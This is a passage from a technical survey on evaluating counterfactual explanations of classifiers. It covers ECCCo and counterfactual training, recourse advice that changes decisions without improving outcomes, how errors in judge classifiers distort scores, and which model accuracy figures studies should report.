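|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues' method | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues' method | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

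REVISE's counterfactuals were equally realistic for the ordinary networks and the joint energy models, so they don't show that the ordinary networks had learned much less about the data. ECCCo's counterfactuals were nearly as realistic as REVISE's for the joint energy models, but the least realistic of the three for the ordinary networks. A developer could use this difference as a warning about the ordinary networks.

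The evidence is weaker on images. For both networks tested on handwritten digits, ECCCo's counterfactuals were less than 2% closer to the model's samples than those from Wachter and colleagues' method, and they were less realistic. The faithfulness score also favors ECCCo by design, because both rely on the same energy.

A deeper problem with calling this energy "what the model has learned" is that the model's probabilities do not determine it. A classifier computes probabilities using only the differences between its raw scores, so raw scores of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 5 and 3, about 0.88 and 0.12. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities for every possible input but have different energies, and ECCCo could return different counterfactuals for them. Training gives the energy a meaning in a joint energy model, but in an ordinary classifier the energy is partly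 a by-product of training that has no effect on any decision.

### Changing the model instead

If a faithful counterfactual is implausible because of what the model has learned, a better explainer can't fix it without hiding the fault. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change the model instead. They repeatedly generate counterfactuals for some of the training examples during training, and add two main penalties to the usual classification loss. The first trains the network to score real members of the new class higher than finished counterfactuals, so that unrealistic inputs stop being an easy way to change the label. The second trains it to label unfinished counterfactuals correctly, using them as adversarial examples because they are still very close to the original input.

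The method can also protect features that people cannot change, such as age. It ignores any difference in a protected feature between the counterfactual and the real example, so the network has to use other features to tell the two apart. For linear models under certain assumptions about the data, the researchers prove that this makes the model relatively less sensitive to the protected feature.

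They compared this training with ordinary training on nine datasets, six of which are in the table, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. "Distance from real examples" and "cost" are given as percentage changes relative to ordinary training. Cost measures how much an input must change to reach the counterfactual when some features are protected. The validity figures are for counterfactuals without protected features.

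| Dataset | Distance from real examples | Cost | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (artificial) | −59% | −43% | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit (loans) | −11% | −66% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Adult (census) | No clear change | No clear change | 0.99 | 0.68 |
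| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction in implausibility of up to 90%, but it comes from a second measure and from the artificial circles dataset. On the measure in the table, implausibility fell by an average of about 26% for the four artificial datasets and 8% for the five real ones. The comparison also includes only valid counterfactuals. On the credit card data, more than a quarter of the searches failed after counterfactual training, and if these were for the difficult inputs, excluding them would make the results look better. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that lower validity is expected when training removes unrealistic solutions that require little change to the input, and that longer searches can raise it.

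Accuracy on deliberately perturbed inputs improved greatly, and accuracy on ordinary test data stayed about the same on most datasets. The exception was Give Me Some Credit, where ordinary accuracy fell substantially. The researchers suspect that the original accuracy depended on spurious correlations, which is possible, but the experiment doesn't show it. On the same dataset, the network also became more sensitive to age, the feature the method was supposed to protect.

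Counterfactual training makes counterfactuals resemble the training data, so it cannot correct errors already in those data. If every positive X-ray has a marker in the corner, a realistic counterfactual for "positive" will have the marker too. The method also produces a new model, whose counterfactuals do not explain the old model's decisions.

### Advice that changes the decision but not the outcome

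The true class matters in practice when people act on counterfactuals. König and colleagues distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the true outcome. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have COVID-19. Symptoms are good evidence of infection, so an accurate model will use them. A counterfactual may then recommend suppressing a cough with cough drops, which changes the prediction but not the infection.

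Advice can cause errors even if the model is the best possible. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, point out that when the features don't fully determine the outcome, the best model's boundary lies where both outcomes are equally likely. The model's prediction for a counterfactual at the boundary is therefore as likely to be wrong as right.

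Suppose a lender rejects 40% of its applicants, and 10% of those would have repaid, so 4% of all applicants are wrongly rejected. Every rejected applicant then changes just enough to reach the decision boundary and gets a loan. If the change raises their chance of repaying to 50%, half of them default, which is 20% of all applicants. If it changes only their features and not their chance of repaying, 90% of them default, which is 36% of all applicants. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the error rate of the best model rises in both situations, under mild assumptions about the effort that changes require.

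Calling such advice harmful is too simple when the improvement is real. The share of rejected applicants able to repay has risen from 10% to 50%, which is good for many of them, although the lender and those who default are worse off. A safety margin would help here. If the advice took people to a point where 90% repay, the errors in this group would fall back to 4% of all applicants. However, a margin doesn't help people whose chance of repaying stays the same.

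An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021), proposed recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome. In their 2022 work, König and colleagues dropped the first requirement, because it would rule out some cheap and effective improvements just because the current model fails to recognize them. Their method looks for the least costly action $a$ that satisfies

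$$P(Y_{\text{after}} = 1 \mid \text{do}(a),\, x) \ge \gamma$$

where $x$ describes the person now, $\text{do}(a)$ means that she carries out the action, and $\gamma$ is the required probability of a good outcome. Only causes of the outcome can meet this requirement by changing it, so the method recommends a vaccination instead of cough drops.

Improvement then leads to acceptance if the decision system gives people an accurate score after they act. Suppose the system accepts scores above $t$. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most $t$, so if the average score is $\gamma$, the share accepted must be at least

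$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, this is 90%.

König and colleagues tested the improvement-focused method on simulated people whose true outcomes they could calculate. They compared it with ordinary counterfactuals and with causal recourse, which accounts for how features affect one another but still aims only at acceptance. Where people could game the model with little effort, both of these alternatives had improvement rates close to zero. In a hiring example based on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, both recommended only polishing one's profile, such as by adding commits (saved changes to code). The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or work experience, which takes far more effort. Where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse led to improvement, but only for about 50% of people, because it aimed for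 a score of 0.5.

### Advice after retraining

In the same experiments, other models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data, often rejected people who had followed advice aimed at acceptance. Switching models made almost no difference to people who had followed the improvement-focused advice. A lender could promise to honor its advice anyway, but König and colleagues call this "a binding commitment to misclassification" if the advice doesn't improve the outcome.

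Following the advice can cause a model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people who follow advice will still be accepted after the lender or employer retrains its model on data that include them. If many job applicants add meaningless commits, GitHub activity stops predicting skill, and the retrained model will not use it. The paper shows that, when there are no hidden common causes, advice can become invalid only if it tells people to change an effect of the outcome, as in this example, or depends on such an effect.

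The second problem can arise even when the advice is to change a real cause. In one of their examples, half of the applicants have a degree, and a hidden trait, autonomy, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are all active on GitHub, and they are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45. Those without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and only the qualified ones are active. The model accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified, and rejects only applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

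All the rejected people have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they get degrees, only the 18% with an autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. On paper, all the new graduates look the same as the earlier ones. If the new graduates make up 20% of the data for the next model, the share of qualified people among active graduates falls from 55% to 43%, and the new model rejects all active graduates, including those who had their degrees from the start. An explainer that required a 90% chance of improvement for each individual would not have advised the rejected people to get degrees.

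König and colleagues also tested the methods on five kinds of simulated data and on a model of first-year college grades fitted to real data. For the college data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after retraining. The rate for people who had followed improvement-focused advice didn't change in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiment shows what happens when gaming is attractive but doesn't measure how often that is the case.

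Repeated retraining may not solve the problem. Avasarala and colleagues simulated rounds of advice and retraining on data about loan applicants. When people responded strongly to the advice, refitting the lender's model from scratch each round never produced a stable solution, but adjusting it in small steps moved it steadily toward one. On credit card data from Taiwan, both approaches converged. Models that accounted for people's responses had lower error than one that ignored them, and the gap grew as the responses became stronger. These results depend on causal relationships that the researchers estimated from the data or assumed, because they did not observe real borrowers following the advice.

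Improvement-focused advice depends on the same kind of causal knowledge. It is also not enough for someone who wants to contest a decision, so König and colleagues suggest giving her an ordinary counterfactual as well. If the model rates a visitor as a COVID-19 risk because of her country of origin, the counterfactual would show that the model would have rated her risk lower if she came from another country.

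## Checking counterfactuals with a second classifier

Experts can label a few dozen counterfactuals, but rarely the thousands that a comparison of explainers produces, so many studies use a second classifier as a judge. A tiny change that crosses only the explained model's decision boundary depends on that model's particular weights, and should not change the prediction of a classifier with other weights. A change that really turns an image of a nine into a seven should change both predictions.

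### What each score counts

Hvilshøj and colleagues define the oracle score as the share of counterfactuals on which the explained model $f$ and the judge $o$ give the same label:

$$\text{oracle score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} 1[f(c) = o(c)]$$

In their experiments, $C$ contains only valid counterfactuals, so the score is the share of successful label changes that the judge also puts in the target class. If $C$ also includes failures, an image that both classifiers still put in its original class counts as a success. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* rejects the oracle score for this reason and recommends oracle target accuracy, which is the share of all counterfactuals that the judge puts in the target class, regardless of how the explained model labels them.

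Graph and image papers from 2026 use the non-adversarial rate, which is again the share of successful label changes that the judge confirms, but the judge is trained differently. Bechtoldt and Bender distil their judge from the explained model, so it learns from the model's predictions instead of the true labels. They also report the non-adversarial flip rate, which is the number of confirmed changes divided by the total number of inputs.

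Suppose an explainer produces 100 counterfactuals for a two-label model, and 80 of them change the model's prediction. The second classifier assigns the new label to 64 of those 80 and to 5 of the 20 that leave the prediction unchanged.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle score, valid counterfactuals only | 64/80 | 0.80 |
| Oracle score, all counterfactuals | (64 + 15)/100 | 0.79 |
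| Oracle target accuracy | (64 + 5)/100 | 0.69 |
| Non-adversarial rate | 64/80 | 0.80 |
| Non-adversarial flip rate | 64/100 | 0.64 |

Scores that ignore failures favor explainers that succeed only on easy inputs. On a set of molecules labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring, D4Explainer had a perfect non-adversarial rate of 1.000 but changed only 29% of the predictions. Bechtoldt and Bender's own explainer, GDCE-I, had a rate of 0.966 and changed 89%. The two explainers' flip rates, which count failures, were 0.29 and 0.86, and are a much better guide to which one to use.

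### What the judges found

Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three explainers on handwritten digits. The first is Wachter and colleagues' smallest-change method. The second also follows the model's gradients but pulls the image toward a typical member of the new class. The third uses an invertible network that both classifies and generates images, so it explains a different model from the other two. They scored the same counterfactuals twice, using classifiers trained on differently scaled pixel values.

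| Explainer | Oracle score, first judge | Oracle score, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 73% | 48% |
| Typical-member method | 38% | 39% |
| Invertible network | 93% | 92% |

Both classifiers ranked the invertible network first, and its digits also looked the most convincing to the researchers. Two other common scores wrongly favored Wachter and colleagues' method. Pixel distance favored it because its changes were tiny, and so did a realism score that compares summary statistics of the original and changed images.

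*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* applied the same explainer to different models. The explainer uses the explained model's gradients to generate a new image, but first adjusts them toward the gradients of a separate robust classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes. The table gives the range of oracle target accuracy across the available oracle classifiers for photographs, with closely related target classes such as cheetah and leopard. The last column shows the results when the explainer used only the explained model's gradients.

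| Explained model | Accuracy | Validity | Oracle target accuracy | Without the robust classifier's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 57.9% | 0.84 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.65–0.76 |
| AlexNet | 63.3% | 0.99 | 0.32–0.43 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Swin | 87.3% | 0.90 | 0.30–0.64 | 0.01–0.28 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.8% | 0.95 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.01–0.20 |
| Untrained copy of AlexNet | 0% | 0 | 0.14–0.23 | 0–0.04 |

The robust network is the least accurate of the trained models, yet the judges accepted far more of its counterfactuals. The explainer can change the more accurate models' predictions with edits that have little effect on other classifiers. A developer should therefore treat a low score here as evidence of a real weakness in the model rather than a fault in the explainer.

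None of the untrained copy's counterfactuals is valid. The oracle classifiers still put about a fifth of them in the target class, because the robust classifier had steered the images there. Without the robust classifier, the score fell almost to zero. An explainer can therefore raise its oracle target accuracy by using information that the explained model has not learned. The study suggests discarding every counterfactual that fails to change the explained model's prediction.

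### How a judge's errors change the score

Judges make mistakes too. Let $p$ be the share of counterfactuals that truly belong to their new class. The judge's sensitivity $s$ is the share of these that it puts in that class, and its specificity $t$ is the share of the others that it keeps out. The judge then accepts

$$q = s\,p + (1-t)(1-p)$$

of all the counterfactuals. The first term counts the successes it recognizes and the second counts the failures it lets through.

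If the judge has $s = t = 0.85$, an explainer that succeeds 80% of the time scores $0.85 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.71$, and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0.50. The true gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.21 because the formula multiplies every difference in $p$ by $s + t - 1$, which is 0.70 here. A perfect explainer would score only 0.85, and one that never succeeds would score 0.15.

Smaller gaps are harder to detect. With a factor of 0.70, a study needs about twice as many counterfactuals ($1/0.70^2 \approx 2$) as it would with a perfect judge. With $s = t = 0.60$, the factor is 0.20 and the study needs about 25 times as many. But the ranking of the explainers stays the same as long as $s + t$ is above 1 and the judge has the same $s$ and $t$ for every explainer.

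*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* tests this with six judges, whose AUCs ranged from 0.756 to 0.864. They ranked the methods almost identically. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.949. Without ties, this means that the rankings disagreed on about one pair in 40. If each judge's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, $s = t = 0.69$ for the weakest judge and 0.78 for the strongest. A true gap of 0.30 would then measure 0.11 with the weakest judge and 0.17 with the strongest. The ranking can stay the same despite this much shrinkage, but the scores mean little unless we know which judge produced them.

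### When the order does not survive

The digits experiment shows that a judge's error rate can differ between explainers. If it never did, the second judge's scores would be a straight-line function of the first judge's. The line through the other two explainers' scores predicts about 73% for Wachter and colleagues' method, but its score from the second judge was 48%. The explainers' ranking stayed the same only because their scores were so far apart. Hvilshøj and colleagues also trained ten judges from different random starts and found the same ranking, but all ten had the same architecture.

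When two explainers' success rates are closer, the second classifier can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose explainer A succeeds 70% of the time and explainer B 50%. The second classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both and a specificity of 0.9 for A, but its specificity for B is only 0.5 because B's failures contain patterns that also affect it. It then accepts $0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66$ of A's counterfactuals and $0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70$ of B's, so it ranks B higher.

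Something like this may have happened in the diffusion study. With AlexNet as the judge, counterfactuals for a classifier called UnetE scored higher than those for Swin, 0.48 against 0.41. With ConvNeXt as the judge, those for Swin scored higher, 0.64 against 0.57. The scores varied so much between groups of images that this reversal could be due to chance. But ConvNeXt and Swin each accepted more of the other's counterfactuals than any other judge did, which would make sense if the two have learned similar features.

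Language models are also used to judge counterfactuals made by rewriting a text. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), even the best judge differed from people by 22.78% on average. If the difference were the same for every explainer, their ranking would not change, but a difference this large could easily allow a reversal like the one between A and B.

### A judge's accuracy on ordinary inputs

Estimates of $s$ and $t$ from the judge's results on held-out data can be badly wrong for counterfactuals, because explainers tend to stop just past the model's boundary, where classifiers make most of their mistakes.

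The earlier model puts the boundary between "low" and "high" at 0.6 instead of 0.5, for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. All its counterfactuals are truly "high", but it labels 40% of them "low", so only 60% belong to the class it assigns them. The table shows how two judges assess these counterfactuals.

| Judge's boundary | Judge's accuracy on ordinary inputs | Counterfactuals accepted | Correct verdicts on counterfactuals |
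|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.62 | 88% | 40% | 0% |

The second judge labels everything near 0.6 "low", so it rejects all the correct counterfactuals and accepts all the wrong ones. The two judges are equally accurate on ordinary inputs, but the second judge's errors go in the same direction as the model's. A judge trained on the same data as the model may well have errors in that direction too.

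### Errors that the model and the judge share

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, concede that the non-adversarial rate would not detect a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data. Their results suggest that this matters in practice. They explained a blond-hair classifier trained on photographs in which hair color matched the person's sex 98% of the time. SCE, an explainer that optimizes each image using gradients, often changed the prediction by adding masks and textures to faces.

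The researchers tested whether counterfactuals are useful by retraining the classifier on them. A teacher picked out the counterfactuals in which the hair color had not really changed, and the researchers added these to the training data with their original label. "Gain" is the share of the classifier's error that retraining removed, averaged over the four combinations of hair color and sex in real test images. If average accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, Gain is 25%.

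| Explainer | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SCE | 96.5% | 23.4% |
| DAE | 95.4% | 5.0% |
| DiDAE (the paper's own) | 82.7% | 35.5% |

The explainer with the lowest non-adversarial rate of the three was the most useful for repair. This evidence is limited, because SCE's results come from a single training run, DAE's Gain varied widely between runs, and on an artificial dataset SCE had both the highest rate and the highest Gain. Gain also still depends on a judge, since the teacher in this experiment was another classifier, trained on data without the misleading link between hair and sex. But the final measurement uses real images with known labels, so an explainer can't raise it just by affecting two classifiers in the same way.

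Errors shared by the model and the judge are easier to find when a rule gives the true label. In Bechtoldt and Bender's benzene experiment, software can check whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. One of their models labelled every test molecule correctly. GDCE-I changed 94.8% of its predictions, and the judge confirmed 98.9% of those changes. But only 86.4% of the chemically valid counterfactuals had gained or lost a ring as their new label required. Every attempt to remove a ring succeeded, so the errors were molecules that the model labelled as having a ring when they had none.

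Valid molecules make up about 30% of the changed predictions, and the judge rejected only 1.1% of the changes. Even if all the rejected ones were valid molecules, they would account for less than 4% of the valid group, while almost 14% of that group was wrong. The judge must therefore have approved the wrong new class for about one in ten valid molecules. Neither the model's perfect test accuracy nor the judge's near-perfect agreement revealed these errors.

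A more extreme case in the same table shows that two classifiers can agree on counterfactuals that aren't valid molecules. CF² had a non-adversarial rate of 0.972 on benzene, but chemistry software could not read any of its counterfactuals as valid.

A distilled judge learns its labels from the explained model, so it shares that model's errors by design. On a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, the explained model had an accuracy of only 64.8%, and the judge still confirmed 95.8% of the changes that GDCE-I made. A high confirmation rate shows that the changes do not depend on one set of weights. It can't show that a tweet's sentiment changed, because the model that supplied the judge's labels is wrong about a third of the time.

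### Checking what should have stayed the same

A second classifier can confirm a counterfactual's new label but miss unwanted changes elsewhere in the image. Hvilshøj and colleagues tested this with digit images whose labels depend only on ten pixels in the top-left corner, not on the digit. Wachter and colleagues' method had an oracle score of 88%. Hvilshøj's team then trained another classifier to recognize the digits and measured how much its probabilities changed between each original and its counterfactual. This measure, the Label Variation Score, showed that Wachter and colleagues' method had also altered the digits, while the invertible network had not.

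The chest X-ray study tests image generators that show, for example, how a patient's X-ray would look with a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). It uses separate judges for effusion, sex, age and the direction of the X-ray beam. One generator, HVAE, changed the effusion label in 99% of cases, compared with 66% for RadCF, the study's own generator. But after HVAE's edits, the judge for sex gave the patient's original sex in only 77% of cases, compared with 97% for RadCF, and HVAE's images were by far the least realistic. A researcher who looked only at the effusion judge would choose HVAE, even though it changed much more than the disease. Six effusion judges might not reveal this either, since all six might respond to the same exaggerated signs.

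These additional judges need a baseline. When RadCF changed the beam direction, the effusion judge's output matched the original effusion status in only 73% of cases. Some of the other 27% may be due to damage from the edit, and some may be X-rays that the judge would have misclassified even without the edit. Running the judge on the unedited X-rays separates the two.

### Choosing and validating a judge

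A developer can use a distilled judge to check whether a counterfactual reflects what the model has learned or a quirk of its weights. If the hair classifier relies on sex, a counterfactual that changes only the person's sex is a useful discovery, and a distilled judge should confirm it. A scientist needs a judge that would reject the same counterfactual because the hair is still blond. That judge has to be trained on true labels, preferably with data that lacks the misleading patterns the model learned. For the COVID-19 networks, this would mean X-rays from hospitals that supplied both positive and negative images. A judge trained on the original X-rays from another random start would probably also respond to laterality markers.

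Judges with different architectures are worth adding, but averaging their scores hides disagreements like the one over Swin and UnetE. Researchers should also run the judge on counterfactuals made for an untrained copy of the model. In the diffusion study, this control scored up to 0.23, so a trained model's score of 0.30 was much less impressive than it looked.

Human labels, or a rule like the one for benzene rings, are still needed. Experts can label a random sample of counterfactuals from each explainer without knowing which explainer made them or how the judge classified them. Suppose the judge accepts 71% of an explainer's 5,000 counterfactuals, and in a sample of 200, the experts accept 80% and the judge accepts 72%. Adding the 8-point difference to the judge's overall 71% gives a corrected estimate of 79%. This correction works even if the judge's errors differ between explainers,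 because each explainer has its own sample.

The sample also shows whether the judge is worth using. If the true share is 80%, 200 expert labels alone estimate it with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Adding a judge with $s = t = 0.85$ in this way lowers the standard error only to about 2.7 points, while a judge with $s = t = 0.95$ lowers it to about 1.6. Having the experts label another hundred counterfactuals would help more than adding the weaker judge.

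## What a study should report about the model it explains

In their survey of graph counterfactuals, Prado-Romero and colleagues list which measures the papers behind fourteen explainers used for evaluation. Five papers used validity and three used some form of fidelity. Only the GCFExplainer paper used the accuracy of the explained model.

The list covers measures of evaluation, so the other thirteen papers may still mention accuracy somewhere. For example, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) reports test accuracies between 0.84 and 0.99 in the last row of an appendix table about its seven datasets. Amara and colleagues found that seven of eleven papers reported the model's accuracy, and their count is probably a better guide to how often readers can find the number.

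Even when readers can find a model's accuracy, it may not be the number they need. Bajaj and colleagues calculate fidelity only for inputs with a positive true label, such as molecules that cause mutations, but their model's accuracy of 0.91 is for all the molecules. If the two classes were equally common, its accuracy on the molecules that cause mutations could be anything from 0.82 to 1.

### How accuracy affects trust

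Accuracy also matters to the people who see the explanations. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested this in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, using three classifiers that label tweets as offensive or not, with accuracies of 0.97, 0.76 and 0.03. The third was the same kind of network as the first but was trained with every label reversed, so it was almost always wrong.

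Each classifier appeared in three versions, which highlighted the four words in a tweet that mattered most to the prediction, four random words, or nothing. Each of the 327 participants (286 after exclusions) saw one of the nine combinations. They labelled 15 tweets on their own, labelled the same tweets again after seeing the classifier's answers, and then filled in a questionnaire about trust. The last column of the table shows how often they switched to a wrong answer from the classifier, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

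| Accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Important | 2.7 | 36% |
| 0.97 | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 0.97 | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 0.76 | Important | 2.6 | 12% |
| 0.76 | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 0.76 | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 0.03 | Important | 1.9 | 7% |
| 0.03 | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 0.03 | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy affected self-reported trust more than the explanations did, and no explanation raised it. Random highlighting clearly lowered trust in the classifier with 0.76 accuracy. The 36% is weak evidence that a faithful explanation can persuade people to accept a good model's rare mistakes. The good model made only about one mistake in 15 tweets, and each combination had about 32 participants, so the difference between 36% and 6% is roughly ten people. Papenmeier and colleagues say that this measure needs validation.

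The worst classifier's explanations were about as faithful as the best one's. Its four highlighted words were enough to reproduce its prediction for 97% of tweets, compared with 98% for the best. It was also just as easy to predict, since anyone could choose the opposite of the correct label. Participants nevertheless rated it as much less predictable. That reaction is sensible for someone who wants correct labels, though a developer could make the classifier excellent by swapping its two outputs.

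The paper concludes that faithful explanations cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier. But its participants had just judged the same tweets themselves and could see the classifier's mistakes. A patient looking at a heatmap of her own X-ray can't spot mistakes that way, so she depends on someone telling her how often the model is right. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of user studies, lists a follow-up by the same group called *It's complicated*.

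### The reporting list

Each item below helps readers notice a particular mistake.

| What to report | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy and the share of the most common class | Explaining a model that has learned little as if it had learned the task |
| Training accuracy | Treating memorized accidents as general patterns |
| Accuracy for each true class, and errors for each predicted class | Relying on an average that hides a class the model usually gets wrong |
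| Calibration | Taking the model's confidence at face value |
| Whether the explained inputs were in the training data | Interpreting a score with the wrong accuracy |
| Validity and fidelity, separately for right and wrong predictions | Blaming the explainer for the model's errors |
| Scores of a random explainer | Crediting an explainer with changes that are easy to find |
| Scores on a perfect model, where one exists | Blaming the model for the explainer's errors |
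| Explanations of other equally accurate models | Taking one model's habits for facts about the world |
| Explanations of an untrained copy | Crediting training with something that was there before it |
| Agreement with human labels, if a judge checked the counterfactuals | Trusting a judge that shares the model's errors |

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters for every score that measures a fall in confidence, and for counterfactuals that must reach a certain confidence. It also matters to users. In Cau and Spano's two user studies, on loan approval and on screening job candidates, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of correct decisions and over-reliance.

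However, a model's confidence is a poor guide to which explanations are good. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate the chance that a shot in soccer scores a goal, and asked people who knew the sport to rate SHAP explanations of 1,050 shots. The model's confidence separated highly rated explanations from poorly rated ones with an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

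The ratings measure whether people agreed with an explanation, not whether it describes the model. But confidence was also a poor guide to explanation quality in simulated tests where a good explanation had to be faithful and stable as well as plausible. Its AUC was 0.62 on breast cancer surgery data and 0.24 on sleep data, where the more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. A study that explains only confident predictions will therefore include fewer wrong predictions, but not necessarily better explanations.

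The soccer study also does well to report the model's performance on the inputs it explains. Stradiotti and colleagues trained the model on 21,337 shots from the English, Spanish, German and French leagues, explained shots from the Italian league, and reported an AUC of 0.81 on those same Italian shots. AUC is a better choice than accuracy here because most shots miss.

Confusing training inputs with new ones can change a score a lot. Suppose a two-label model has an accuracy of 0.98 on its training data and 0.77 on new data, and an explainer always finds a valid counterfactual. The explainer's label-based fidelity is then $2a-1$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy on the explained inputs. This gives 0.96 for training inputs and 0.54 for new ones.

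A random explainer and a perfect model are most useful when a study uses both. On the survey's Tree-Cycles graphs, the model was a program that searches for cycles, and it made no mistakes. Random edits had a validity between 0.51 and 0.58, and three trained explainers, CLEAR, MEG and CF², had 0.53, 0.53 and 0.47. Model errors can't explain these low scores, and the comparison with random edits shows that the explainers had learned nothing useful about which edges to change.

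### Leaving weak models out

Some researchers exclude weak models altogether. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, a November 2026 benchmark, compare ways to calculate Shapley values for data that change over time, such as recordings of people walking. A classifier counts toward the benchmark's averages only if it meets two conditions:

- Its held-out accuracy is at least 0.05 above chance.
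- Its training accuracy is at most 0.30 higher than its held-out accuracy.

Three classifiers failed, including POTR, which estimates the severity of Parkinson's disease from a patient's walk. Its accuracy was 0.374. With three levels of severity, chance is 0.333 and the minimum acceptable accuracy is 0.383. The other two were convolutional networks for artificial data with repeating patterns. The first had an accuracy of 1.000 on its training data and 0.500 on new data, and the second had 0.940 on its training data and 0.365 on new data. The paper excludes the second network because of the gap between these two accuracies, but 0.365 is also below the minimum of 0.383.

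Papillon and colleagues calculated no explanations for POTR because, they say, explaining a classifier that hasn't learned its task "grades noise", and explanations of the overfitted networks would describe memorization instead of the structure of the data. Both reasons make sense for a scientist. But a failed model still has behavior to explain, and SHAP explained it for Molnar and colleagues' overfitted model. If a hospital had already bought POTR, an auditor would want to know what drove its scores, precisely because most of them were wrong.

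The benchmark's results support this objection. On artificial data, the right answers are the exact Shapley values of the trained classifier, so they exist however accurate the classifier is. Papillon and colleagues also reported the errors for the two overfitted networks, but left those errors out of the averages. The table shows one of these networks next to the two admitted classifiers for the same data. An error of 0 means the explanation correlates perfectly with the right answer, and 1 means no correlation.

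| Classifier | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Error of KS-Marginal | Error of KS-VAEAC | Error of WindowSHAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.993 | 0.845 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Convolutional network (excluded) | 0.940 | 0.365 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The three explainers differ in how they hide part of a recording. KS-Marginal replaces it with the same part of another recording, KS-VAEAC generates a replacement that fits the visible parts, and WindowSHAP-S uses zeros. Of the three classifiers, the excluded network gives KS-VAEAC its lowest error, WindowSHAP-S its highest and KS-Marginal its middle one. KS-VAEAC does badly on all three because the repeating pattern makes the time windows nearly interchangeable. These results are no evidence that explanations of a failed model are only noise.

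The exclusion is easier to defend on real data, where nobody knows the right answers and the benchmark uses removal tests, which can provide little evidence about an explainer when the model is weak. A benchmark can also reasonably rank explainers by how they perform on models that work. The best policy is probably to leave results from weak models out of the averages but still publish them, as Papillon and colleagues did for the overfitted networks.

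The rule needs some changes before other studies adopt it. "Chance" means one divided by the number of classes, which is too low when the classes differ in size. For the blood-brain barrier molecules, 77% of which belong to one class, the cutoff would be 0.55, and a model could pass while doing much worse than always guessing the larger class. A fixed cutoff also ignores sampling error. The simple network in the table was right on 79 of 200 recordings, and three fewer correct answers would have excluded it.

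A more serious problem is that the rule uses an overall accuracy even where the benchmark explains several copies of a model. For the Parkinson's data there are three copies of each, and researchers test each copy on a patient who was not in its training data. The two admitted models have these accuracies:

| Model | Overall | First patient | Second patient | Third patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
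| MotionBERT | 0.698 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MotionAGFormer | 0.726 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The first copy of each model did worse than chance and would fail the rule if judged alone, yet its explanations count toward the averages. Scores on these data sometimes varied widely between patients. For one explainer of MotionBERT, the correlation between the attributions and the effect of hiding joints averaged 0.03, with a spread of 0.35. If the benchmark published each patient's scores, readers could see whether the failed copy caused the variation.

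### Comparing with an untrained copy

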